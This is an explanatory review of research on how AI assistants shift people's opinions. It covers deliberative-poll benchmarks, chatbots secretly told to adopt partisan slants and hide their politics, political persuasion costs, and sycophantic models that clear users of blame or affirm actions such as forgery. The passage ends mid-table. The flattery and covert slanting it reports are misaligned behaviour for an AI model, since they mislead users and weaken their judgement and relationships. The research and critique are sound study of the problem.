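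In the policy discussions, the model's only hidden instruction was not to reveal its name or developer. Participants started with an editable message that asked the model to be a discussion partner and help them explore their own views. That is more reflective than a quick question typed between other tasks, but nobody asked the model to take a side. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

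Afterwards, 44% of the people who had discussed a policy said that the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 points on questions about how chatbots should behave. The researchers call these shifts modest compared with those from models instructed to persuade. The averages count movement in either direction, and some of it would have happened without the discussion. If one person goes from 5 to 6 and another from 5 to 4, the average movement is 1 point but the average opinion hasn't changed. The 0.94 is equivalent to 9.4 on a 100-point scale, and it matches the effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found for chatbots told to persuade only by coincidence, because their figure is a net shift towards one side, measured against a control group.

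The six models influenced people to a similar degree. They seemed to differ on one topic, emission targets, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for running twelve tests. With about 43 people per model on each topic, the experiment could easily have missed small differences. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most measures. How much people like an assistant may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

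### Deliberative polls as a standard of good influence

The researchers wanted to judge whether these shifts were for the better without deciding which policies are right, so they used deliberative polls as their standard. The political scientist James Fishkin developed this method in the 1980s. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views on some proposals. The citizens then read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups, question experts who disagree with each other, and answer the same questions again. The second set of answers is supposed to show what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider the issue.

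The 65 proposals in the experiment came from four polls held in the United States between 2019 and 2023. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support after the AI conversations with the average change in the poll. Proposals that gained more support among the deliberating citizens also tended to gain more among people who talked to an assistant. This association was statistically significant for both the political questions and those about chatbots.

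The travel group showed no such association, which suggests that discussing the topic produced the association. But the travel group had only about 85 people per topic, compared with about 255 in the discussion group, so a weak association would have been harder to detect there.

Deliberation also brings people's opinions closer together, but the AI conversations did not reproduce this effect. In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points. After the AI conversations, it was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The overall spread of opinions grew slightly, but not significantly more than in the travel group, so the discussions may not have caused the increase.

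The researchers suggest that sycophancy could explain the difference, but their data can't confirm this. Trials that compare flattering assistants with unmodified ones test the idea more directly. A simpler possible explanation is that a deliberative poll puts people in a room with others who disagree, whereas someone alone with an assistant mostly decides which questions come up.

Agreement with a deliberative poll is only indirect evidence that an influence is legitimate, because the comparison doesn't cover how people reached their opinions. Suppose support for nuclear power rises by half a point in a poll because participants question engineers about safety. An assistant that invented a reassuring statistic could produce the same rise and would score equally well on the benchmark. *DeliberationBench* acknowledges that the two processes may work quite differently, and does not recommend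 training models to match the polls.

A mismatch doesn't prove that an influence is harmful, either, because the assistant may supply a fact that the organisers' briefing left out or that has emerged since. The researchers excluded immigration and many other issues because the relevant information had changed since the polls, so the benchmark misses some of the most heated subjects in American politics.

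An association across 65 proposals can also hide exceptions. An assistant could match the polls on nearly all of them but push the other way on the two or three that affect its developer's profits. The benchmark is therefore more useful for detecting problems than for showing that an assistant's influence is legitimate. Researchers would come closer to testing legitimacy if they checked the accuracy of what the assistant told people and asked for their opinions again after they had heard the best opposing case.

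### Assistants with a political slant

An assistant may also lean to one side without being told to persuade anyone. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each use one of three versions of GPT-3.5. The researchers secretly told one version to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", another as a "radical right US Republican", and the third as a neutral citizen. They also gave the partisan versions a side to take on each topic and told them to conceal their politics, but did not tell them to change anyone's mind.

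In one task, participants used the assistant to learn about two obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve, and the Lacey Act, a 1900 law against trafficking in wildlife and plants. About four-fifths began by asking what the subject was, and only about 6% asked for the assistant's opinion. Even so, participants' opinions often moved towards the assistant's side. On subjects that liberals usually favour, both Democrats and Republicans were less supportive after using the conservative version than after using the neutral one. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, the conservative version raised Democrats' support, and the liberal version lowered support in both parties.

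The liberal version had no detectable effect on support for the liberal topics, apparently because the neutral version had already raised that support in both parties. So an assistant can move opinions without a deliberate slant. Someone who has never heard of the Lacey Act may come to support it just from reading a plain account of what it does.

In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the assistant their plan, discussed it and then revised it. Democrats who used the conservative version moved 5.7% of the budget out of education and 2.7% out of welfare, and added 5.5% to veterans' services and 3.0% to public safety. Republicans who used the liberal version took 6.6% from public safety and added 5.0% to education. In both cases the changes to education differed significantly from those in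 the neutral group, but not all of the other changes did.

The budget task comes closer to ordinary persuasion than the first task. The researchers had told the assistant to favour more money for particular services, and 48% of participants asked for its opinion. According to a GPT-4 analysis of the conversations, the three versions still used broadly similar persuasion techniques. They differed more in what they emphasised. The conservative version talked about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about equity and vulnerable residents. These are all fair considerations, so a user who checked the assistant's facts might find nothing wrong.

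Just over half of the people with a partisan version recognised that it was biased, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, and people who spot a bias may differ in other ways from people who don't.

These results are better evidence of what a slanted assistant could do than of what ordinary products are doing. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one. Few companies would release an assistant as opinionated as the two slanted versions. Fisher and her co-authors also measured opinions only immediately after the conversations, and they used a model now several generations old.

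The obscure subjects probably made people easier to influence. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 Americans each chose an issue that mattered to them and described their position on it. They then exchanged up to four rounds of messages with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them. People held to their positions about equally firmly whichever chatbot they talked to.

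Participants' feelings about the parties did change. Those who had talked to a chatbot from the opposing party that agreed with them felt less one-sided warmth towards their own party than those who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party, by 5.3 points on a 100-point scale. When 1,627 of them answered again at least four weeks later, nearly all the differences between the groups had disappeared.

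The participants had just written down their position and then rated their agreement with a summary of it. Most people will agree strongly with their own words, and they may not want to contradict them a few minutes later. The result is therefore weak evidence that a partisan chatbot can form opinions but not change them. A better test would give the same slanted assistant to people with and without settled views and ask both groups the same questions.

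### AI compared with human persuaders and advertisements

Any assistant's effect adds to the persuasion people already face. Hölbling and colleagues combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that compared AI with human persuaders, and found that the two were about equally persuasive on average. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a plausible range of −0.05 to 0.09. This figure compares AI with humans, so it doesn't mean that AI had no effect on people.

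The results varied more between studies than chance would explain. The model, the subject and the format (a conversation or a single message) together accounted for 82% of that variation, but with only twelve estimates, that figure may mostly reflect noise. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average therefore describes older models, and is compatible with the later finding that newer models beat expert debaters.

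Two of the twelve estimates came from experiments that compared chatbots with videos. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state residents pay. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. On a five-point scale combining three questions, the chatbot raised support by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 points for the chatbot and 0.20 for the video. A second experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign advertisements on three issues and again found no advantage for AI.

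The follow-up also shows how much retention can depend on the measure. On the five-point scale, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained. On the tuition question alone, the share of people in favour had risen by about 13 percentage points and was still up by about 5, so 38% of the effect remained. That 38% is close to what Hackenburg and colleagues found after a month.

Three of the same researchers then tested newer models and found AI more persuasive than advertisements (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). They ran two experiments, in August and November 2025, with 19,145 people in total. In the first, chatbots raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are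 not comparable with effects measured in points on a 0–100 scale.

The researchers had planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. They instead used a figure from their earlier experiment, adjusted for differences between the samples. On that basis, the effect was 13.6 points for chatbots and 5.9 for the advertisement. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people from a single group to the chatbot or the advertisement.

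Besides better models, longer output and different instructions could help explain AI's improvement. The typical chatbot wrote fewer than 300 words per conversation in the earlier experiments, compared with 614 and 757 in the newer ones. The earlier instructions stressed listening, rapport and simple language, while the newer ones either left the method to the model or asked it to provide information.

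The table shows results from the second of the newer experiments, in which every chatbot argued against the participant's initial view. It gives the increase, in percentage points, in the share of people taking the chatbot's side.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to persuade with information |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
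| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The estimates are rough, with standard errors of 2 to 5 points. Still, the instruction to rely on information, which had worked best in the British experiments, gave no overall advantage here and seems to have made GPT-5 much less persuasive. The researchers copied that instruction from the British study, so its wording can't explain the difference. The importance of facts may depend more on the model than the British results suggested. Opinions shifted more in conversations where the chatbot urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, but a chatbot may be more likely to suggest a petition to someone who is already changing their mind.

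*DeliberationBench* also tested GPT-5 and Grok 4, and found no clear differences between models. Models may differ much less in their effects when they are not trying to persuade than when they are.

### What it costs to start a conversation

In all of these experiments, researchers supplied the audience, but a campaign has to find its own. The cost estimates mentioned earlier come from Chen and colleagues, who first bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a political chatbot. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations in which the person wrote at least one message. Including about 5 cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty leaves a lasting change of opinion, as their five-week result suggests, each persuaded person costs $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

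Offering people $1 to talk brought the cost down to $53, and recruiting them through the survey site Prolific brought it down to $48. Neither method reaches many people. Of the 8,253 users who saw the paid offer on Meta, 73 (under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the offer to 130 million American adults would persuade about 57,000. Prolific has only around 110,000 active users in the United States.

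The $100 estimate for traditional methods is for video advertisements. AI looks cheaper by this estimate, which depends on an assumption that strongly favours the chatbot. The researchers had asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect in the experiment would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The $100 estimate uses the 1% figure for the video but assumes that the chatbot keeps 100% of its effect.

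With the median answer, the video's lasting effect would be 0.7 percentage points instead of 0.05, and the cost would fall from $100 to about $7. Advertising would then be far cheaper than any of the three ways of finding people for the chatbot. The researchers say they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the people who came through Meta seemed less willing to engage than those on Prolific. The experiment is good evidence that few people accept an invitation to talk politics with a chatbot, but much weaker evidence about which method is cheaper.

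People already come to ordinary assistants with questions, so somebody who controlled a popular one could slant its answers without paying for conversations. Chen and colleagues name this as one of the main dangers. The size of the danger depends on how many people ask about politics, which the total number of users doesn't show, and on how much they trust the answers. A 2024 Pew Research Center report, which Fisher and colleagues cite, found that few Americans trusted ChatGPT's information about elections.

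Luettgau and colleagues, cited in *DeliberationBench*, found that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. If someone would have found much the same information with a search engine, the assistant itself contributes less than a comparison with a chat about travel suggests.

### From one conversation to a population

The effect on a whole population is the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect that remains. For example, if 5% of the public had one conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and 1.9 points remained months later, as in the comparison with expert persuaders, average public opinion would move by 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points on a 100-point scale.

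A weaker influence that reaches more people could have a larger overall effect. If 40% of the public used an assistant with a slight slant that left a lasting shift of only half a point, the average would move by 0.2 points. These numbers are also invented, and the slant would have to point the same way for everyone. Slants in different companies' assistants may not cancel out, because earlier work cited in *DeliberationBench* found that models' political biases are highly correlated.

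A shift of 0.1 points on an opinion scale does not mean that 0.1% of votes change. Most people who move slightly on the scale will still vote the same way, while a few who were close to undecided may switch. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* notes that research in other fields has found effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond. A tiny shift could decide a very close election, but so could advertising, the weather and many other small influences.

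The calculation so far assumes one conversation per person, but regular users have many. Suppose each conversation adds an effect *E*, and a share *ρ* of the accumulated effect survives until the next one. The total is *E* + *ρE* after the second conversation and *E* + *ρE* + *ρ*²*E* after the third. With more conversations, it approaches *E* ÷ (1 − *ρ*).

If each conversation has an effect of 2 points (an invented figure) and 40% of it remains after a month, the total effect of monthly conversations has a limit of 2 ÷ 0.6, or 3.3 points. If the effect fades at a constant rate, 40% retention over four weeks means about 80% over one week, so the limit for weekly conversations is 2 ÷ 0.2, or 10 points. On this reasoning, how often people use an assistant could matter more than how persuasive any single conversation is.

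The formula assumes that the effects add up, which needs testing. The tenth conversation about a pension reform will probably contain few new arguments. If each weekly conversation were half as effective as the one before, the total effect would peak at 2.6 points after the second week and then decline. But Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow attached to them, in which case later conversations could have larger effects than the first.

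The assumption about how effects fade matters just as much. If 15% of each effect were permanent, which is one possible reading of the ten-month results, 52 weekly conversations with an effect of 2 points each would leave a permanent shift of more than 15 points. Few people could move that far on a single issue without reaching the end of the scale, hearing a contrary argument or having doubts of their own, so the effects cannot simply keep adding up.

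Researchers could find out where it fails by randomly assigning people one, four or twelve conversations on the same issue over three months, and asking for their opinion before and after each one. To learn about everyday use, they could give volunteers different assistants, some with a mild slant, to use for their own purposes, and survey them for a year without telling them to discuss politics.

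## Advice on personal conflicts from an assistant that takes the user's side

People also ask assistants about their own lives, and an assistant can influence them just by telling them they did nothing wrong. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of a large sample of conversations with the company's assistant in March and April 2026 were requests for personal guidance, and 12% of those concerned relationships. That is fewer than one conversation in a hundred, but in a survey of single Americans, nearly half of those under 30 had asked an AI for relationship advice.

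People who describe a quarrel usually give only their own side, so an assistant that accepts their account will tend to blame the other person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often assistants side with the user and ran three experiments on how this affects people.

### How often assistants approve of what users did

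Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and open models from Meta and DeepSeek. They looked for what they call social sycophancy, which is broader than agreement with a stated opinion. For example, if a user writes that he thinks he did something wrong, and the assistant replies that he did what was right for him, it has contradicted him but still taken his side. The researchers measured social sycophancy as the share of replies that explicitly approved of the user's action, out of all replies that explicitly approved or disapproved.

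The models answered three sets of messages:

- **General advice.** These 3,027 questions came with human answers, from Reddit users or professional advice columnists. The humans approved of the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher on average.
- **Forum posts.** On the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers chose 2,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models cleared the author in 51% of cases.
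- **Harmful actions.** These 6,560 statements described things like lying about having sent documents or forging a supervisor's signature. The models approved in 47% of cases.

Overall, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure is easy to misread as a proportional increase. The chart for general advice labels each model with its difference from the human rate of 39%, which suggests that the 48% is a gap in percentage points and that the models approved about 87% of the time. A proportional increase would put their approval rate at only about 58%.

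The rates also leave out most of the replies. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), human checkers could not reliably separate neutral replies from ones that approved only by implication, so the main analysis dropped both. For a typical model, the analysis kept replies to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions and 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. The models still approved far more often than humans when the researchers counted the dropped replies in other ways.

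The forum result is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. The models could give only a verdict, and choosing at random would also have cleared about half of the posters. To show that the errors favour the user, researchers would need to include posters whom the forum had cleared and check that the models rarely blamed them. Dana Calacci, a researcher at Pennsylvania State University, points out in Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* that changing the pronouns or tone of such posts can flip a model's verdict. She takes this as a sign that models can be even more sycophantic than the study found. But if verdicts flip so easily, some of the disagreement with the forum may be noise.

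The forum may also be a poor standard, as Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University suggested in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng's main objection, quoted in a blog post by Simanaitis (2026), *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, is that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect how people deal with each other, since people flatter each other too. A friend who hears about a quarrel is probably more supportive than a stranger who votes on it online. Meng also warned that a less agreeable assistant might seem less empathetic and lose users.

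In their reply, also titled *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers accept that no single human standard is right, because people use an assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, sometimes all at once. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect an assistant to be neutral. Paid online judges gave similar results, and the researchers leave open whether close friends would. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison with humans, as long as readers don't take these strangers to represent the people users would otherwise have asked.

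### What agreement did to people

Two of the three preregistered experiments used imagined conflicts. Participants read one of four dilemmas and imagined being the person who wrote it. The dilemmas were adapted from forum posts where other users had blamed the writer. Participants then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum users. The first experiment (804 people) also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second (801 people) varied whether participants believed that a human or an AI had written it.

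In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own. The researchers asked them to recall a conflict very similar to one of four kinds of dispute, such as excluding someone or interfering in someone else's business, and turned away the many volunteers who could not. They chose fairly minor disputes in which either side might be right, partly to spare participants distress. Each person then exchanged eight rounds of messages with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

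Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three answers into one score for willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows the differences in ratings between participants who used the agreeable assistant and those who used the critical one. The trust scales run from 0 to 7 and the others from 1 to 7.

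| | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Would use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

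The live chat is the closest to ordinary use, and it changed people's judgements the least. With ratings converted to a 100-point scale, people felt about 17 points more in the right and were about 8 points less willing to repair the relationship. People's views of an imaginary quarrel are easier to change than their views of a real one that they have already thought about.

A friendly tone made no difference to these judgements, so the influence seems to come from the content of the replies. This is probably partly because the agreeable assistant rarely brought up the other person's point of view. Its approval could also sound impartial. Stanford University (2026) describes a test message from a user who had spent two years pretending to his girlfriend that he was unemployed. The model replied that his actions seemed "to stem from a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the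 relationship.

Participants described the agreeable assistant as objective about as often as they did the critical one. In the second experiment, agreement had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers did not assign that belief at random, though, so these people may also have differed in other ways.

People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had written it, but it shifted their judgements by a similar amount. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested more explicit warnings on 2,800 people, each of whom discussed a real dispute with an agreeable chatbot. Depending on the group, the chat had either no banner or one saying that the chatbot was not human, that it was sycophantic, or that it was sycophantic and that sycophancy can harm relationships and well-being. The labels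 changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how it influenced them. This matches the results for slanted writing tools, where telling people about the bias did not help.

### Which assistant moved people?

The critical assistant in these experiments had instructions to find fault with whatever the user had done, so it was not a neutral adviser. The 17-point difference could mean that agreement made people more sure of themselves, that criticism made them doubt themselves, or both. If the two assistants had equally strong effects, each would account for about 8 or 9 points. The data can't distinguish between these explanations because the live experiment had no group without an assistant, and participants gave their ratings only after the conversation.

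The average scores also look less dramatic than the differences between groups. Judging from the published differences and percentages, people in the live chat averaged roughly 4.4 out of 7 on willingness to repair the relationship if they had the agreeable assistant, and about 4.9 if they had the critical one. Most people with the agreeable assistant were probably undecided about apologising or mildly in favour of it.

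There is also no record of who was at fault in the live conflicts. If a blameless person became surer that they had done nothing wrong, the agreeable assistant improved their judgement, and the critical one would have harmed it. The paper's claim that sycophancy distorts judgement therefore rests mainly on the imagined conflicts, where the forum had at least given a verdict.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group. When they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. They also checked that the agreeable assistant approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial products did. By that reasoning, the experiment compares the kind of assistant people were using in 2025 with a stern one. The comparison is useful, but few people want an assistant that condemns everything they do.

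Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) later addressed this problem in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* by comparing an agreeable assistant with a neutral one that presented several points of view. They made the assistant neutral by passing each reply through the model a second time to remove approving language. Cheng and Lee also worked on this project, so it is not an independent check.

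In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation about a conflict with the agreeable assistant did not make people blame the other person more, or see that person's point of view less well, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, but the result suggests that a good part of the difference in the *Science* experiments may have come from the critical assistant.

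It is also unclear whether people would have acted on their answers, because nobody checked whether participants went on to apologise. The closest measure of behaviour was a message that people in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person. In it, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the agreeable one. This is better evidence than a rating because people had to decide what to say, but apologising to an imaginary flatmate has no consequences. Researchers could contact participants in a live experiment two weeks later and, with permission, ask the other person in the conflict whether anything had changed.

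### The incentive for developers

The same conversations that left people less willing to apologise also left them more satisfied with the assistant. They rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were about 13% more likely to come back. If a developer compares two versions of an assistant that differ only in how readily they side with the user, the more agreeable one will win on users' ratings and probably also on how often users return. Only the user rates the conversation, so the ratings don't reflect the effect on the person who didn't get an apology. Using these ratings in post-training can further amplify the assistant's tendency to side with the user, as Shapira and colleagues show.

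These figures have the same weakness as the others, since people may simply have disliked being told off. Ibrahim and colleagues tested the preference more fairly by letting 500 people talk briefly to an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without labels and in random order. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than those who chose another assistant to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many users therefore seem to want agreement without thinking it improves the advice.

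Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem of sycophancy, and suggest that regulators could require developers to test for it before releasing a model. Their argument is sound if developers optimise for users' immediate approval, but developers can also score replies in other ways.

Anthropic reported that an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance from its assistant, and in 25% of those about relationships. These rates can't be compared with the 49%, because the classifier used a different definition and the conversations were not selected for bad behaviour. Users challenged the assistant's view in 21% of the relationship conversations, more often than on any other subject, and the assistant was twice as likely to be sycophantic when challenged.

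The company then trained newer models on invented relationship problems. A copy of the model, rather than users, graded the replies against the company's written principles. In a test on real conversations that had gone badly with older models, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor. The company was testing its own products, with its own models as judges, and could not tell how much of the improvement came from the new training. Still, the result suggests that developers can partly choose how agreeable their models are, though a competitor with a more agreeable model might attract more users.

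### Three weeks of agreeable advice

All the effects described so far were measured in a single session. The other experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues examined how an assistant's agreement affects people's relationships, including over several weeks. The five main studies ran between January and April 2026, used a version of GPT-4o, and included 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations in total.

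The first study asked 228 people what kind of support they wanted. They valued care and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, with 391 people, the agreeable assistant scored higher than the neutral one on the two kinds of support that people had valued more from someone close to them, care (by 0.54 standard deviations) and reassurance (by 0.73), but not on practical advice.

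The third study asked 592 people to name a friend, relative or partner they would normally talk to about their problem. After discussing it with the agreeable assistant, they expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (by 0.26). These effects are small and concern a conversation that had not happened. Someone who has talked a problem through may reasonably want to talk about it less, even if the listener didn't flatter them, though the neutral assistant gave people the same chance to talk.

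The fourth study recruited 1,400 American adults, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity, and analysed data from 1,364 of them. Some used no AI for the study. The rest had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each over three weeks, with an agreeable, neutral or challenging assistant. They chose from 16 topics, all about doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked topics where unwarranted approval would matter most, so the effects may be larger than in a typical mix of questions.

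People with the agreeable assistant still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the assistant, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker than in the neutral group on a 7-point scale (about 6 points out of 100). They were also less satisfied with their social life, averaging 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group (a difference of about 3 points out of 100). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

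The researchers suggest that the agreeable assistant raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the assistant, compared with only 0.13 points in the agreeable group. The smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on social satisfaction. People felt more understood by the agreeable assistant, but not significantly less understood by others. Feeling more understood by the assistant could plausibly have made their friends less satisfying, but the evidence for this is correlational.

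The evidence that the effect builds up is limited, although the paper's title refers to an effect "over time". The change in whom people wanted to ask for advice appeared early and stayed about the same size throughout the three weeks. Only people's feeling that the assistant understood them grew with repeated use, even though the assistant could not remember earlier conversations. Commercial assistants increasingly remember past conversations, which could make the feeling stronger.

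Including a group without AI was a good idea, but those participants answered only the first and last surveys. The two main results come from the weekly surveys, so they compare the agreeable assistant only with the neutral one. It is therefore unclear whether three weeks with an agreeable assistant leaves someone less satisfied with their friends than using no assistant. The final survey showed no sign that agreement changed people's intellectual humility or made them rate themselves more favourably than the average person.

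The study also didn't measure anything after people stopped using the assistant. The last survey came at the end of the three weeks, when participants had just finished a dozen conversations. A 3-point difference in social satisfaction could disappear within days, or it could last if people had got used to sorting out quarrels without the friend they used to call. Asking the same people a month later whom they had gone to with their most recent problem would help show whether the effect lasted.

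## Whether an agreeable assistant makes views more extreme

If agreement makes people more confident in a quarrel, it might do the same for their politics. An assistant that agreed with everyone would then polarize people, pushing those who lean in opposite directions further apart. Three studies have tested parts of this idea, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In one, flattering chatbots made political attitudes more extreme. In another, an ordinary chatbot made people surer of wrong guesses in a number puzzle. In the third, which covered a much broader set of decisions, ordinary chatbots brought people closer to agreement.

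### Flattering and disagreeable chatbots on political issues

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants. Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the unmodified model, some with a version instructed to validate their view, and some with a version instructed to question it. A control group talked about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated how strongly they supported gun control, and how certain they were, before and after.

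Extremity is how far an answer lies from the middle of the scale. If a supporter of gun control moves from 70 to 73 and an opponent moves from 30 to 27, both have become 3 points more extreme.

The flattering chatbot raised extremity by 2.7 points and certainty by 4.0, according to Iyer. The disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.3 points compared with the control group and also lowered certainty. The researchers had expected the unmodified model to make attitudes more extreme as well, but it had no significant effect.

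These shifts are small, and their apparent size depends heavily on the comparison. The gap between the flattering chatbot and the disagreeable one was 5 points, nearly twice the effect of flattery alone. The experiments on personal conflicts also compared an agreeable assistant with a critical one, so they don't isolate the effect of agreement.

After talking to a flattering chatbot, people were also more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such effect at the end of their three-week trial, so it may not last with repeated use, or it may depend on the subject of the conversation.

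Participants enjoyed the flattering chatbots more and preferred them to the disagreeable ones. They also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A person who wants a neutral source might therefore pick a chatbot instructed to agree with them.

The second experiment extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal healthcare, with 1,019 participants and GPT-5. The third, with 1,183 participants and models from three companies, separated the effect of facts from that of validation by having some chatbots supply facts and others only validate or disagree. The flattering version left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable version did when the chatbots gave facts, but there was no detectable difference when they gave none. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. People's attitudes seem to have moved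 because they heard facts from only one side, much as facts accounted for most of the persuasion by chatbots that argued openly.

As of January 2026 the work was still a preprint without peer review.

### How a well-chosen example creates false confidence

A chatbot can mislead someone without telling them anything false. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) note that a chatbot is likely to give an affirming answer whether a person asks if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. They wanted to know what happens when someone treats such answers as independent evidence.

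The experiment used an adapted version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 supplied the sequences for the second and third rounds.

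Suppose a woman guesses that the numbers must be even and go up by two each time. The chatbot shows her 8-10-12, which fits both her guess and the true rule, that any three even numbers will do. To see how much surer she might become, suppose that she considers only these two rules, thinks them equally likely, and assumes that the numbers go no higher than 100. Only 48 sequences fit her rule, while 125,000 (50 × 50 × 50) fit the true one.

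If she believes the chatbot drew its example at random from the sequences the true rule allows, 8-10-12 had a 1 in 48 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 125,000 chance under the wide one. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by the ratio of these chances, about 2,600. She should now be more than 99.9% sure of the narrow rule, which is wrong.

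Her calculation is correct, but it rests on a wrong assumption about the example. The chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it matched her guess, and would have done so whichever rule was true, so the ratio should have been 1 and her confidence should have stayed at 50%. A random even sequence such as 40-12-88 would have ruled out her guess.

Batista and Griffiths prove a related result for groups of people who reason by Bayes' rule and choose each guess in proportion to how likely they think it is. Suppose 70% of the group guess the narrow rule and 30% the wide one, and each person then gets an example that fits their own guess. The expected split afterwards is still 70 to 30. Each person grows surer, but the group gets no closer to the truth. This happens even if nobody is stubborn or wants to be right.

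In the experiment, the researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences.

| Chatbot | What it showed someone who guessed "increases by 2" | Found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a fixed list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | An even sequence that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
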